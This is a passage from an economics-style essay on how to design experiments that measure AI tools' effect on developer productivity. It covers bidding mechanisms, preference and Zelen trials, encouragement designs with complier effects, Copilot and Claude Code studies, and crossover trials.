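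2. Researchers draw a price at random from a range they fixed in advance.
3. If the price is at least as high as the stated amount, the developer gives up AI for the month and receives the price, which may be more than they asked for.
4. If the price is lower, the developer keeps AI and receives nothing.

Suppose the least a developer would accept to give up AI is $2,000. If they state $3,000 and the price turns out to be $2,500, they miss a deal that would have left them $500 better off. If they state $1,000 and the price is $1,500, they must give up AI for $500 less than it is worth to them. At any price outside the gap between the true and stated figures, lying makes no difference. Because the stated figure affects whether the deal happens but not the price, telling the truth is always at least as good as lying.

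Several recent AI experiments have used this idea with participants as buyers. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid part of a fixed sum for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 for success. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants to bid on weekly subscriptions to AI models. It told them that a bid could not change the price, so a truthful bid was best, and tested whether they understood.

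Researchers can ask people how much money they would need to go without AI, then carry out the deal for only a few of them. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people who designed games with a coding agent said how much they would pay to do the job rather than skip it, and a spinner gave each answer a 1% chance of counting. At that rate, METR could ask 349 people and take AI away from three or four. This would be cheap, but people have less to lose from a careless answer when it has only a 1% chance of counting. Three or four people are also far too few to measure productivity without AI, which would require carrying out the deal often.

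### Paying people to leave Facebook

In a large experiment published in 2020, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 61% would do it for less than $102, and these people made up the main sample. The researchers then randomly offered each of them either $102 or nothing. They offered a tiny fraction of users an amount drawn from a wider range, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

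More than 90% of the people offered $102 to leave Facebook complied. The comparison was therefore close to a clean trial of leaving Facebook, but only for people willing to do so for $102. It provides no estimate for the 39% who were unwilling.

An AI version would be harder to run because a developer can use AI on a second computer without leaving any public trace, whereas the researchers could check whether a Facebook profile was still active. It would also cost more, since $102 is a small fraction of the 29% of a month's salary in METR's survey. However, people valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. Developers may likewise overestimate how much they would miss AI. If so, a short paid trial could make some of them willing to join a longer one.

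### Selective trials

The Facebook experiment used the amounts people stated mainly to decide who entered the comparison. In 2012, Sylvain Chassang, Gerard Padró i Miquel and Erik Snowberg proposed "selective trials", in which people's bids change their odds of getting the treatment. The final assignment is still random, so researchers can estimate the effect separately for people who value the treatment a little and people who value it a lot.

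The random-price procedure already works this way. Suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $4,000. A developer who states $1,000 has a 75% chance of going without AI, and one who states $3,000 has a 25% chance. Imagine equal numbers of each, all with tasks that take 10 hours without AI. With AI, the tasks take 9 hours for the $1,000 developers and 6 hours for the $3,000 developers.

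| Stated amount | Chance of keeping AI | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10 | 9 | −10% |
| $3,000 | 75% | 10 | 6 | −40% |

The correct figure for the whole group is −25%, the average of the two time changes. If researchers ignored the bids and compared everyone who kept AI with everyone who didn't, they would get −32.5%, because three quarters of the people who kept AI are developers who bid $3,000. They have to compare people who bid similar amounts and then average the results.

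Economists call the effect at each level of valuation the marginal treatment effect. If $W$ is a person's willingness to accept, it is

$$\text{MTE}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\text{AI}) - Y(\text{no AI}) \mid W = w\,\big],$$

the average effect among people who would be exactly indifferent between keeping AI and giving it up for $w$. In the example, it is −1 hour at $1,000 and −4 hours at $3,000. Researchers usually have to infer this quantity from how the average changes as the price changes, as in the calculation for the 30 developers who joined for $2,000. A selective trial observes the valuations directly. Averaging the marginal effects over everyone gives the overall effect, provided that the range of prices covers everyone's valuation.

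Bids can also help explain a disappointing result. If a trial finds that AI saves little time, the tool may be poor, or participants who expected nothing from it may not have bothered to learn it. Chassang and his coauthors were particularly interested in this problem because people tend to put more effort into a treatment they value.

Bidding could be most useful for the tasks that developers withhold. For example, a developer might want $1,800 to spend 20 hours without AI on a task that AI could finish in 2 hours. If the price is drawn at random between $0 and $2,000, a developer who asks for $1,800 has a 10% chance of having to do the task without AI, and would then be paid at least $1,800. In principle, developers who bid honestly therefore have no reason to withhold a task.

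Developers might invent tasks to collect payments, so researchers should ask for a list of planned work before explaining the bidding. Researchers would also need many tasks, because only one in ten would show how long the work takes without AI.

### Setting the odds without paying anyone

*Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments* (Narita, 2021) replaces real payments with an artificial market. Every participant gets the same imaginary budget to spend on chances of receiving the treatments they want. A treatment's price is lower for the people it should help most, according to earlier data. A computer adjusts the prices until demand matches the number of places, then limits the probabilities so that everyone keeps some chance of each treatment. Because researchers know each person's probabilities, they can compare people with the same ones and estimate the average effect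 without bias.

Narita tested the design in a simulation based on an experiment in Kenya that protected springs from contamination. It covered 1,540 households, each with at least a 20% chance of either condition. Households' average willingness to pay for the condition they got was about 89% higher than under ordinary randomization. The estimates of how much protection reduced child diarrhea were almost as precise, with a median p-value of about 0.04, compared with 0.03 under ordinary randomization. Households almost never gained by misreporting their preferences.

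The design would be less useful in an AI trial with only two conditions. If every developer wants AI, they will all spend their whole budget on it, however strongly they prefer it. Their chances of being assigned AI would then differ only with the predicted benefit. Strength of preference would matter if each developer could spread one budget over many tasks and spend more on those they least wanted to do without AI.

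A simple regression that controls for the odds can also misestimate the average effect. As Narita describes, it gives each group a weight proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's chance of treatment. Suppose AI saves one group 1 hour per task and another group of equal size 4 hours. The first group has a 50% chance of getting AI, and the second has an 80% chance because it is predicted to benefit more. The true average is 2.5 hours, but the regression gives about 2.2 because it puts less weight on the group AI helps more. Estimating the effect separately at each level of odds avoids this.

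Better odds of being assigned AI might persuade some reluctant developers to join, much as smaller control groups helped to recruit job-training centers in the 1980s. Narita's simulation could not test this because it used a fixed set of participants.

### Letting people choose

Some medical trials let patients with strong preferences choose their own treatment. *Psychological issues in clinical trial design* (Bradley, 1997) describes one such design, the partially randomized preference trial, which Bradley and Chris Brewin proposed in 1989. Researchers explain the treatments and ask each patient whether they strongly prefer one. Patients with a strong preference get the treatment they prefer, and the rest are randomized. With two treatments, this produces four groups, two chosen and two randomized.

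In a closely related design, the comprehensive cohort, researchers first ask everyone to accept random assignment and let only those who refuse choose their group. Many reviews treat the two designs as the same, but the order of the questions matters because some people with strong preferences may agree to be randomized without knowing they could have chosen.

Random assignment spreads patients' preferences evenly between the groups, but *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) explains that it cannot control how people react once they know their assignment. Bradley worried that patients who join a trial to get a new treatment would be demoralized if they got the old one. But she goes too far in concluding that randomization cannot produce comparable groups when patients have strong preferences, because those preferences are balanced between the groups.

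These designs are very good at recruiting people. In the first published trial of Brewin and Bradley's design, which compared two methods of abortion, only 3 of 373 women declined to take part. But the designs don't necessarily increase the number of people who accept randomization. Bradley describes a study that assigned 273 women with heavy periods to either a preference trial or a conventional one. Almost all of those invited to the preference trial joined, but only 67% of them accepted random treatment, while the conventional trial recruited 70%. *Randomised trials comparing different healthcare settings* compares two English trials of cardiac rehabilitation. The comprehensive cohort recruited 82% of eligible patients and the conventional trial 43%, but both randomized about 40%.

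The additional recruits in an AI trial would mostly be developers who keep using AI, so they would provide no completion times without it. If reluctance to work without AI keeps growing, the randomized part of the trial could almost disappear. *Partially randomised patient preference trials as an alternative design* (Wasmann, Wijsman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 such trials and found that the share of patients refusing randomization ranged from 19% to 99%. In one trial comparing planned cesarean with vaginal birth, 22 women accepted randomization and 2,323 chose for themselves.

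### Do preferences change the results?

*Impact of participant and physician intervention preferences on randomized trials* (King, Nazareth and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 32 medical studies and found that preferences led many people to refuse randomization. But outcomes generally differed little between randomized patients and those who chose their treatment, especially in large trials and after adjustment for patients' initial condition. Wasmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 20 later trials whose results they could combine.

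*Patients' preferences within randomised trials*, however, pooled eight trials of treatments for back, neck and shoulder problems, with 1,594 patients. Those who happened to get the treatment they preferred did better than those with no preference, by 0.16 of a standard deviation. The effect is small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero. Patients who got the treatment they did not want showed no sign of doing worse than those with no preference.

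None of this justifies assuming that developers who refuse to work without AI gain as much from it as those who agree to. Patients choosing between two operations have usually had neither, whereas a developer has used AI on hundreds of tasks and knows at least which ones were tedious without it. *Conceptual framework and systematic review* (2005), a longer report by King and colleagues, itself makes an exception for people with strong preferences based on informed expectations, and recommends considering observational data when few of them will accept randomization.

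A second problem is that a preference group can show how well a treatment works only if some of its members choose each option. When nobody in a preference group had chosen the control treatment, Wasmann and colleagues compared the group with the randomized controls. In an AI trial, this would mean comparing refusers who use AI with volunteers randomized to work without it. If the refusers are faster programmers to begin with, the comparison would overstate the benefit of AI.

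A two-stage design can do better. As *Taking a chance* describes it, chance first decides who may choose a treatment, and the remaining participants get one at random. Both parts of the trial therefore contain the same mix of people. Suppose that in the part with a choice, 80% choose AI and average 6 hours per task, while the other 20% work without it and average 5 hours. In the other part, everyone assigned to go without AI averages 9 hours. If 20% of that group would have averaged 5 hours, the remaining 80% must have averaged 10, because

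$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9.$$

AI therefore cuts the time by 40%, from 10 hours to 6, for people who would choose it. This assumes that getting their choice does not itself affect how fast people work. If half the participants get a choice, each person's risk of having to work without AI against their wishes falls to one in four, but they still have to accept that risk.

### Randomizing before asking for consent

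In 1979, the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed randomizing patients before asking for their consent. Simon, Shortreed and DeBar describe two versions in *Zelen design clinical trials* (2021). With single consent, researchers approach only the people assigned to a new treatment, while the others receive their usual care and generally never hear about the trial. With double consent, researchers approach both groups, and each person learns only about their own assigned treatment. Either way, researchers analyze people who refuse as part of their assigned group.

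Most programmers now normally work with AI, so an AI trial would let one randomly chosen group work as usual and ask the other to give up AI for a month. Suppose tasks take 6 hours with AI and 10 without, and 20% of the people asked agree. The average for the group asked to give up AI would rise from 6 hours to only 6.8, so the trial would measure a 0.8-hour effect instead of 4 hours. Detecting an effect one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many people. Zelen acknowledged that if few patients would accept a treatment, "this experimental plan may be useless".

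Excluding people who refuse would bias the comparison, just as excluding people who break the rules does. Some people decline even mild requests. In *A 12-month structured exercise reduces epicardial adipose volume in a frequency-dependent manner*, 13 of 156 people declined consent after randomization and did not enter follow-up, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

The ethical objection is that people in the untold group become research subjects without agreeing to it. *Perceived study-induced influence on the control group in a randomized controlled trial* calls it unacceptable to withhold such vital information from them. US rules for federally supported research allow exceptions if random assignment adds no more than minimal risk and does not harm people's rights or welfare, and if the study would be impracticable otherwise. Simon and colleagues add that the assignment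 should not restrict anything normally available. Asking people to give up AI could meet that condition, since they can say no, but secretly randomizing some of them to a ban could not.

*The adapted Zelen was a feasible design to trial exercise* describes a compromise with two stages of consent. Everyone first agrees to join a general study that follows them over time, and researchers later offer the intervention to a random subset. Developers could similarly agree to have their working time recorded for six months, knowing that researchers might ask some of them to join further experiments. A random subset would later be offered pay to work without AI, and those who declined would still provide data on their work with AI.

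### People who refuse at any price

None of these designs can identify the effect of AI on people who will never work without it, since nobody observes how long they take without AI. But the designs differ in which participants they can identify the effect for and in what they record about those who refuse.

| Design | Whose effect it identifies | What it records about people who always refuse |
|---|---|---|
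| Higher pay | People who accept the payment | How many refuse the highest offer |
| Selective trial | People at each stated amount within the price range | How many state more than the highest price |
| Preference trial | People who accept randomization | Their number, and their times with AI |
| Two-stage design | Participants, including those who would choose AI | Nothing, because they do not join |
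| Zelen's design | People who agree after assignment | Their times with AI, if records cover everyone |
| Narita's design | All participants | Nothing, because they do not join |

Knowing how many people refuse lets researchers put bounds on the average time saving. In the example with 100 developers, suppose only that AI does not slow the missing developers down, so each of them would save between 0% and 100%. With a payment of $500, 60 developers are missing, and the average saving for all 100 could be anywhere from 4% to 64%. With $2,000, the range is 10% to 40%, and with $10,000 it is 18% to 28%. Higher pay narrows the range a great deal even though ten developers never join.

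This calculation requires a list of everyone the researchers invited. A trial that recruits through open advertisements has no such list, because people who dislike its terms never reply. King and colleagues recommend that trials routinely try to report how many eligible people refused because of their preferences.

Researchers could narrow the range further by extrapolating from the savings of 10%, 20% and 40% at successive payments, which suggest that the last ten developers save even more. But those developers may be refusing for reasons unrelated to speed, such as an employer who will not let them fall behind or a fixed deadline.

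## Can a trial offer AI instead of taking it away?

Researchers can avoid the no-AI condition by randomizing an offer of AI, which is known as an encouragement design. They give one group free access to a tool, training in it or just a reminder that it exists, and leave the other group alone. Everyone may use as much or as little AI as they like, so people who hate working without it have no reason to refuse the trial.

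A trial that offers AI is difficult to analyze because some people ignore the offer and some who never receive it use AI anyway. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore the effect of the offer, not of using AI.

### Reminders to vaccinate against flu

Medical researchers have used encouragement designs where they could not withhold a treatment. In the late 1970s, official US guidelines already recommended flu shots for high-risk patients, so a trial could hardly deny them to a control group. Instead, Clement McDonald and colleagues in Indianapolis randomly assigned some doctors to get a computer-printed reminder whenever a patient who should have a flu shot came in for an appointment.

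In data on 2,861 patients from one flu season, about 31% of those whose doctors got reminders had a flu shot, compared with 19% of the rest. Flu-related illness put 7.8% of the first group in the hospital and 9.3% of the second, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The reminders changed whether a patient had the shot in only about 12 cases out of 100. If reminders helped only by causing vaccinations, the whole drop in hospitalizations must have occurred among those patients, and vaccination must have cut their risk of hospitalization by about 12 percentage points (1.5 divided by 0.12).

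### Compliers, always-users and the formula

In 1996, Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin worked out what this kind of division estimates and when it is valid. They classified people by what they would do if they got the offer and what they would do if they didn't.

| Group | Uses AI with the offer | Uses AI without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | Yes | No |
| Always-users | Yes | Yes |
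| Never-users | No | No |
| Defiers | No | Yes |

Researchers see what each person does with the offer or without it, but not both, so they usually can't tell which group someone belongs to. For example, a person who gets the offer and uses AI could be a complier or an always-user.

The offer does not change whether always-users and never-users use AI. If it affects output only by changing use, their average output is the same with the offer as without it. If there are also no defiers, the whole difference in output comes from compliers, and their share of the sample equals the difference in use. The average effect of AI on compliers is therefore

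$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{no offer}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{offer}} - \bar{D}_{\text{no offer}}},$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average output and $\bar{D}$ is the share of the group that uses AI.

Suppose 60% of people with the offer use AI, and their whole group, including non-users, finishes an average of 10.5 projects a year. In the group without the offer, 35% use AI and the average is 10.0. The complier effect is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2.0 extra projects a year. The next table shows one set of invented figures that produces these averages.

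| Group | Share | Projects without the offer | Projects with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-users | 35% | 12.0 (using AI) | 12.0 (using AI) |
| Compliers | 25% | 8.8 (no AI) | 10.8 (using AI) |
| Never-users | 40% | 9.0 (no AI) | 9.0 (no AI) |
| Everyone | 100% | 10.0 | 10.5 |

Among people with the offer, an as-treated comparison would give 2.5 projects instead of 2.0, since users finish 11.5 on average and non-users 9.0.

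An offer can produce defiers by discouraging people who would otherwise have used AI. For example, a training session that explains a company's privacy rules might put off somebody who had been quietly using a chatbot. Suppose 30% of people are compliers who each gain 2 projects from AI and 5% are defiers who each gain 4. The offer raises use by 25 percentage points and average output by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 projects, so the formula gives 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 projects, which is lower than the true effect in either group. A free subscription without training should produce very few defiers.

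### Does the offer work only through use?

The assumption that the offer works only through use is the hardest to defend. In the flu data, an effect of 12 percentage points looks too large, given that only 9% of patients without reminders went into the hospital. Chance could explain it, since the difference in admissions was not statistically significant, but the reminders could also have helped in ways other than through the shot. Keisuke Hirano, Imbens, Rubin and Xiao-Hua Zhou reanalyzed the data in 2000 and estimated that reminders helped patients who would have had the shot anyway about as much as those who had it because of the reminder. The shot cannot explain the benefit to the first group. Perhaps the reminders prompted doctors to take other precautions too.

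An offer of AI could raise output without changing whether people use AI. Training that comes with the offer may teach people to plan their work better, and a manager who urges staff to try a tool may also watch their output more closely. The most serious problem is that the offer may give always-users a better version of AI than they already have. Someone who uses a free chatbot counts as an AI user with or without a subscription to a coding agent, but the subscription may make them more productive.

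In the example above, suppose the offer gives always-users a better tool and raises their output by half a project each. That adds 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 projects to the difference between the groups. Dividing the whole difference by the compliers' share now gives an effect of 0.675 / 0.25 = 2.7 instead of 2.0, even though the compliers' benefit hasn't changed. Researchers could define "use" as use of the tool they offer, but the estimate would then measure the benefit of that tool over whatever people would otherwise have used.

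Researchers can partly check whether the offer affects output only by changing AI use if they randomize it among people who were already using the same tool heavily. Their use should barely change, so if their output rises, the offer is probably affecting it in some other way.

### When nearly everyone already uses AI

Suppose the same trial runs a few years later, when 90% of people use AI with the offer and 85% without it. If AI still adds 2.0 projects to a complier's output, the difference between the groups is now only 0.1 projects instead of 0.5. The standard error of the complier effect is roughly the standard error of the difference in output divided by the difference in use, so for the same precision

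$$\frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{0.60-0.35}{0.90-0.85}\right)^2 = 25.$$

If the standard deviation of output is 3 projects, the first trial would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The later trial would need about 28,000.

A bigger sample would not fix violations of the assumptions, and the same violation would bias the later estimate more than the first. If the training that comes with the offer adds 0.05 projects to everyone's output for reasons unrelated to AI, it inflates the first estimate by 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 projects and the later one by 0.05 / 0.05 = 1 project, which is half of the true effect.

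The main limit of the design is that it cannot measure AI's effect on always-users, who would use AI in both groups. Becker and colleagues reported that some developers turned down METR's second trial because they did not want to work without AI. These developers are always-users. They would happily join an encouragement trial, but the trial would measure only how much they produce with AI, not how much they would produce without it.

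In the table of invented figures, always-users finish 12 projects a year with AI, and might finish either 12 or 6 without it. The trial would collect the same data in both cases. If never-users would gain nothing from AI, the average gain across the whole sample would be 0.5 projects in the first case and 2.6 in the second. When always-users make up 85% of the sample, these averages become 0.1 and 5.2.

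The effect on compliers is not necessarily a lower bound on the effect on always-users because, as with withheld tasks, people who expect more from AI do not always gain more. Paying people to go without AI, as in the trials that estimate marginal treatment effects, would turn some always-users into compliers, but not those who refuse every payment.

### Three companies and GitHub Copilot

The best-known encouragement trials of AI at work took place before most programmers had it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran them in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next few lines of code as a developer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests (sets of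 code changes submitted for colleagues to review) a developer completed each week.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Experiment | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
| Encouragement | Email, later reminders | Email, training, managers | Invitation only |
| Complier effect on pull requests (standard error) | +27% (13) | +18% (19) | +54% (43) |

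Microsoft emailed a randomly chosen half of the developers in its experiment to say they could sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% did so in the first two weeks, perhaps because the others overlooked the message. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, more than five months into the experiment, and within two weeks take-up had reached 42.5%. By then, awareness of AI coding tools was growing, and developers in the control group had begun asking for Copilot. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, and gave them access. By January 2024, take-up in the control group was 64%, close to the 76% in the group offered Copilot first.

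Accenture tried harder to persuade its developers in Southeast Asia to use the tool, offering them an online training session and asking managers to promote it. Take-up rose faster than at Microsoft but leveled off at a little over 60%. The manufacturer invited everyone in random order within about six weeks, so the difference in access was brief.

Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a complier effect of +26% in completed pull requests. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about +6% to +46%. Of the three estimates, only Microsoft's is statistically significant on its own. The estimated effect of the offer itself was much smaller. Before the control groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, developers with the offer completed 4.7% more pull requests, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points,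 so chance could explain the difference.

Because early take-up was low, Cui and colleagues weighted each period in proportion to the gap in take-up between the two groups, so the weeks between Microsoft's reminders and the end of its experiment count heavily. Without the weights, the Microsoft estimate is +11% with a standard error of 25. If the effect of Copilot never changed, the weights only add precision, but if Copilot was improving, the weighted estimate mostly describes the effect in early 2023.

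Developers also counted as users from the first time they tried Copilot, even if they soon stopped. The +26% is therefore the average effect of having started to use it, and developers who gave up after a week pull that average down.

It is unclear how the compliers differed from other developers. Cui and colleagues note that the email might have worked best on junior staff "who still read all incoming emails" and had the most to gain, or on less active developers who write little code. At Microsoft, more recently hired developers were more likely to adopt Copilot, and their output rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, compared with 8% to 13% for longer-serving colleagues. These differences were not statistically significant.

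At Accenture, some developers may have adopted the tool to satisfy their managers. If the managers' attention also made people work harder, the offer affected output through that extra effort as well as through use of the tool. Code quality also did not always improve when developers produced more code. At Accenture, developers who used the tool because they were offered it built (compiled) their code almost twice as often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code they reviewed.

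Accenture laid off 42% of the developers in an earlier experiment and abandoned the experiment, and Microsoft did not keep full records of who used Copilot. Cui and colleagues therefore made an assumption about when the control group started using it, and estimated a complier effect of −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this result lowers the overall estimate from +26% to +21%.

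These trials could estimate the effect of AI on enthusiasts, many of whom would now be always-users and so fall outside a new trial's estimate. Microsoft gave Copilot to only 0.5% of its control group before the experiment ended, so that group contained almost no always-users. Enthusiasts who would have used Copilot at the first opportunity had to wait, which made them compliers, and the estimate covers them. The trials are good evidence about code completion in 2022 and 2023, when companies could still ration it, but they provide little evidence about agents that complete whole tasks.

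### What counts as using Microsoft 365 Copilot?

A larger trial shows how much the complier effect depends on the definition of use. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Firms could buy only 300 licenses each at the time, so assigning some of them by lottery took little away from anyone. Microsoft asked the firms to keep to the random assignment for six months, but some control workers got licenses anyway.

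More than 90% of the workers offered Copilot tried it at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of weeks. Their use varied widely by employer, averaging 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. Firms where the offer greatly increases use contribute many compliers, so the complier effect mostly describes those firms.

Workers with the offer spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Dillon and colleagues defined regular users as people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. They estimated that regular use saved compliers 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the 11.7 hours the average worker spent on email before the trial. The two figures imply that the offer raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.3 / 3.6). If anyone who tried Copilot once counted as a user, the same data would give a saving of only about 1.4 hours a week.

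The 3.6-hour figure assumes that the offer saved no time for workers who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks. If the offer turned 36% of workers into regular users and another 50% into occasional users who each saved half an hour a week, the occasional users would account for 0.25 of the 1.3 hours. The true saving for regular users would then be (1.3 − 0.25) / 0.36, or about 2.9 hours. The formula gives 3.6 because it divides everyone's savings among the regular users alone.

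Both groups could also use other AI tools. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the trial, notes that most workers could use chatbots such as ChatGPT. The trial therefore measures the effect of adding Copilot to whatever AI people already used. It also measures how workers spent their time, not their productivity. Workers who used Copilot regularly may have finished documents 5% to 25% faster, but they did not write significantly more of them, and their time in meetings did not change.

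### Social scientists with Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic began an encouragement trial of a coding agent. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results for researchers who work with quantitative data in fields such as economics and political science. The company recruited 1,208 researchers in the United States and Canada, according to *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026). It set aside 248 who already used coding agents regularly and randomized the other 960. Of these, 400 received two months of a paid plan that includes Claude Code, worth about $200, and 560 were the control group. Anthropic surveyed everyone at the start, after three months and after six.

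Researchers with the offer started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They submitted or posted 3.5% more papers, but the confidence interval runs from −6.4% to +14.5%, so the trial found no clear rise. When another of Anthropic's models graded them, the two groups' papers scored about the same. Six months is a short time in academic publishing, so some of the extra projects may still become papers.

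These figures are effects of the offer. The right denominator for the formula is the gap in use of coding agents. The free plan also increased the share of researchers who used AI to clean data from 25% to 34%, to analyze it from 35% to 42%, and to check whether their results held up under different assumptions from 28% to 39%, but none of these gaps can be used instead. Dividing 14% by the 11-point gap in checking results, for example, would imply that AI more than doubled the number of projects that compliers started, but Claude Code could help people start projects without changing how they check results.

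If that gap was 30 percentage points, the complier effect would be about +47% for projects started and +12% for papers. The confidence interval for papers would run from −21% to +48%, even ignoring any uncertainty about the 30 points. So the offer could have no clear effect on papers in a trial even if the effect on the people who took it up was large.

Leaving out the 248 existing users made the sample smaller but the trial more precise. If the offer raised use by 30 percentage points among the other 960 people and had no effect on use among these 248, including them would have cut the overall gap in use to 24 points. Assuming output varied equally in both samples, the larger sample would then have been only about as informative as a sample of 760 people with no existing users. But the exclusion also meant the trial could not test whether free access raised the output of people who would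 have used an agent anyway.

The existing users were not typical researchers. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey taken just before the trial, 39% of economists used coding agents regularly, compared with 4% of education researchers. Early-career researchers and those at leading universities were also more likely to use them. Over the following months, existing users started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers. Faisal reports that the study attributes these differences to selection rather than to AI. These users may have been more productive before they adopted agents.

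The control group also used AI. In the survey, 81% of researchers had already tried AI in their research, mostly as a chatbot, and members of the control group were free to buy an agent. After the free period, 31% of researchers with the offer paid for the same plan, as did 14% of the control group. Regular use of coding agents among all the researchers surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. A repeat of the trial would have to exclude about twice as many people or accept a much smaller gap in use between the two groups.

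The researchers also reported their own outcomes. People who have just received a $200 gift may be more inclined to report progress, and a project that an agent helps start in an afternoon may be less ambitious than one that takes a month to start. Starting 14% more projects is therefore weak evidence of a 14% gain in valuable output.

### Telling startups how other firms use AI

A trial can offer information about how to use AI instead of offering a tool. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted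 about 40% less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change.

The revenue figure needs care because the largest gains occurred among the top tenth of firms. If half of the startups received the information, the top tenth of that group is about 26 firms, and a few very successful ones could move the average a lot.

Dividing by the change in use would also be risky here. Case studies of well-run companies might improve a startup's strategy even if it never adopted another AI tool, so the information could raise revenue directly. Control firms were finding uses for AI too, so use is a matter of degree. The 12% and the 1.9 times are easier to interpret as effects of the information, which is what an investor or a government running a training program would want to know.

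We can still learn something from this kind of trial about always-users, the developers who would never work without AI. They might respond to training in how to supervise several agents or check the agents' work. A trial that randomized this training could measure how much more they produce when they use AI better, but not how much they would produce without it.

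## Can each person serve as their own comparison?

In a crossover trial, each participant works both with and without AI, in random order, so the trial records how long everyone who joins takes without AI. An encouragement trial never records this for always-users. In the simplest crossover, which *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* calls an AB/BA design, half the participants work with AI first and the other half work with it second.

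The table gives invented average hours per task for two developers. AI saves each of them two hours, and everyone's tasks take an hour longer in August.

| Developer | July | August | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 (AI) | 6 (no AI) | −3 |
| Slow | 10 (no AI) | 9 (AI) | −1 |

The differences average −2 hours, which is the true effect. Each developer's usual speed cancels because it affects both of that developer's months. The August slowdown cancels because it lengthens one developer's AI tasks and the other's no-AI tasks. A trial that ended in July would have compared the fast developer with AI to the slow one without it, and shown a seven-hour saving.

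A crossover needs at most half as many participants as a trial that gives each person one condition, because differences between people cancel out. If people differ from one another as much as one person's results vary from month to month, the crossover needs a quarter as many.

Doctors sometimes run N-of-1 trials, in which they switch one patient between treatments several times. More than 2,000 patients have taken part in published N-of-1 trials, according to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025). Some of these trials help patients decide whether to stop a drug they are reluctant to give up. A developer who uses AI every day is in a similar position.

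METR's trials also compare each developer with themselves, but they randomize individual tasks instead of months. The first trial had only about 15 tasks per developer, too few to measure any one person's gain from AI.

In a crossover trial, every participant works without AI for part of the time, so people who refuse ever to work without it will still not join.

### Fewer tasks without AI

Researchers can assign a smaller share of tasks to the no-AI condition, much as the job-training evaluators shrank some centers' control groups, but they then need more tasks in total for the same precision. If $p$ is the share of tasks with AI, the total needed is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]$. The next table shows how many tasks would match the precision of 100 tasks split evenly, if completion times vary equally in both conditions.

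| Share with AI | Total tasks | Tasks without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 75% | 133 | 33 |
| 90% | 278 | 28 |
| 95% | 526 | 26 |

Raising the probability $p$ of assigning a task to AI from 50% to 90% requires 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, but 44% fewer without AI. Going above 90% reduces the no-AI tasks only slightly more, because their number is proportional to $1/p$ and so can't fall by more than half. To match the precision of METR's second trial, which had about 800 tasks, a trial at 90% would need about 2,200, of which 220 would be without AI instead of 400. Developers would mostly do the extra tasks with AI anyway, so the main added work is recording them.

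Allowing AI on 90% of tasks reduces the number of tasks done without it by less if task times vary more without AI. If their standard deviation is twice as large without AI as with it, this trial needs 4.1 times as many tasks in total as an even split to reach the same precision, and participants do only 18% fewer tasks without AI.

Would developers still withhold tasks if the chance of losing AI were only 10%? Consider again the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and a developer who values an hour at $100 and would do the task with AI anyway. At METR's later rate of $50 an hour, submitting the task earns an extra $100 if the developer gets AI. If not, METR pays $1,000 for the 20 hours, but the 18 extra hours cost the developer $1,800, a net loss of $800. The expected result of submitting the task is therefore

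- a loss of $350 at even odds (0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $800), and
- a gain of $10 at a 10% chance of losing AI (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $800).

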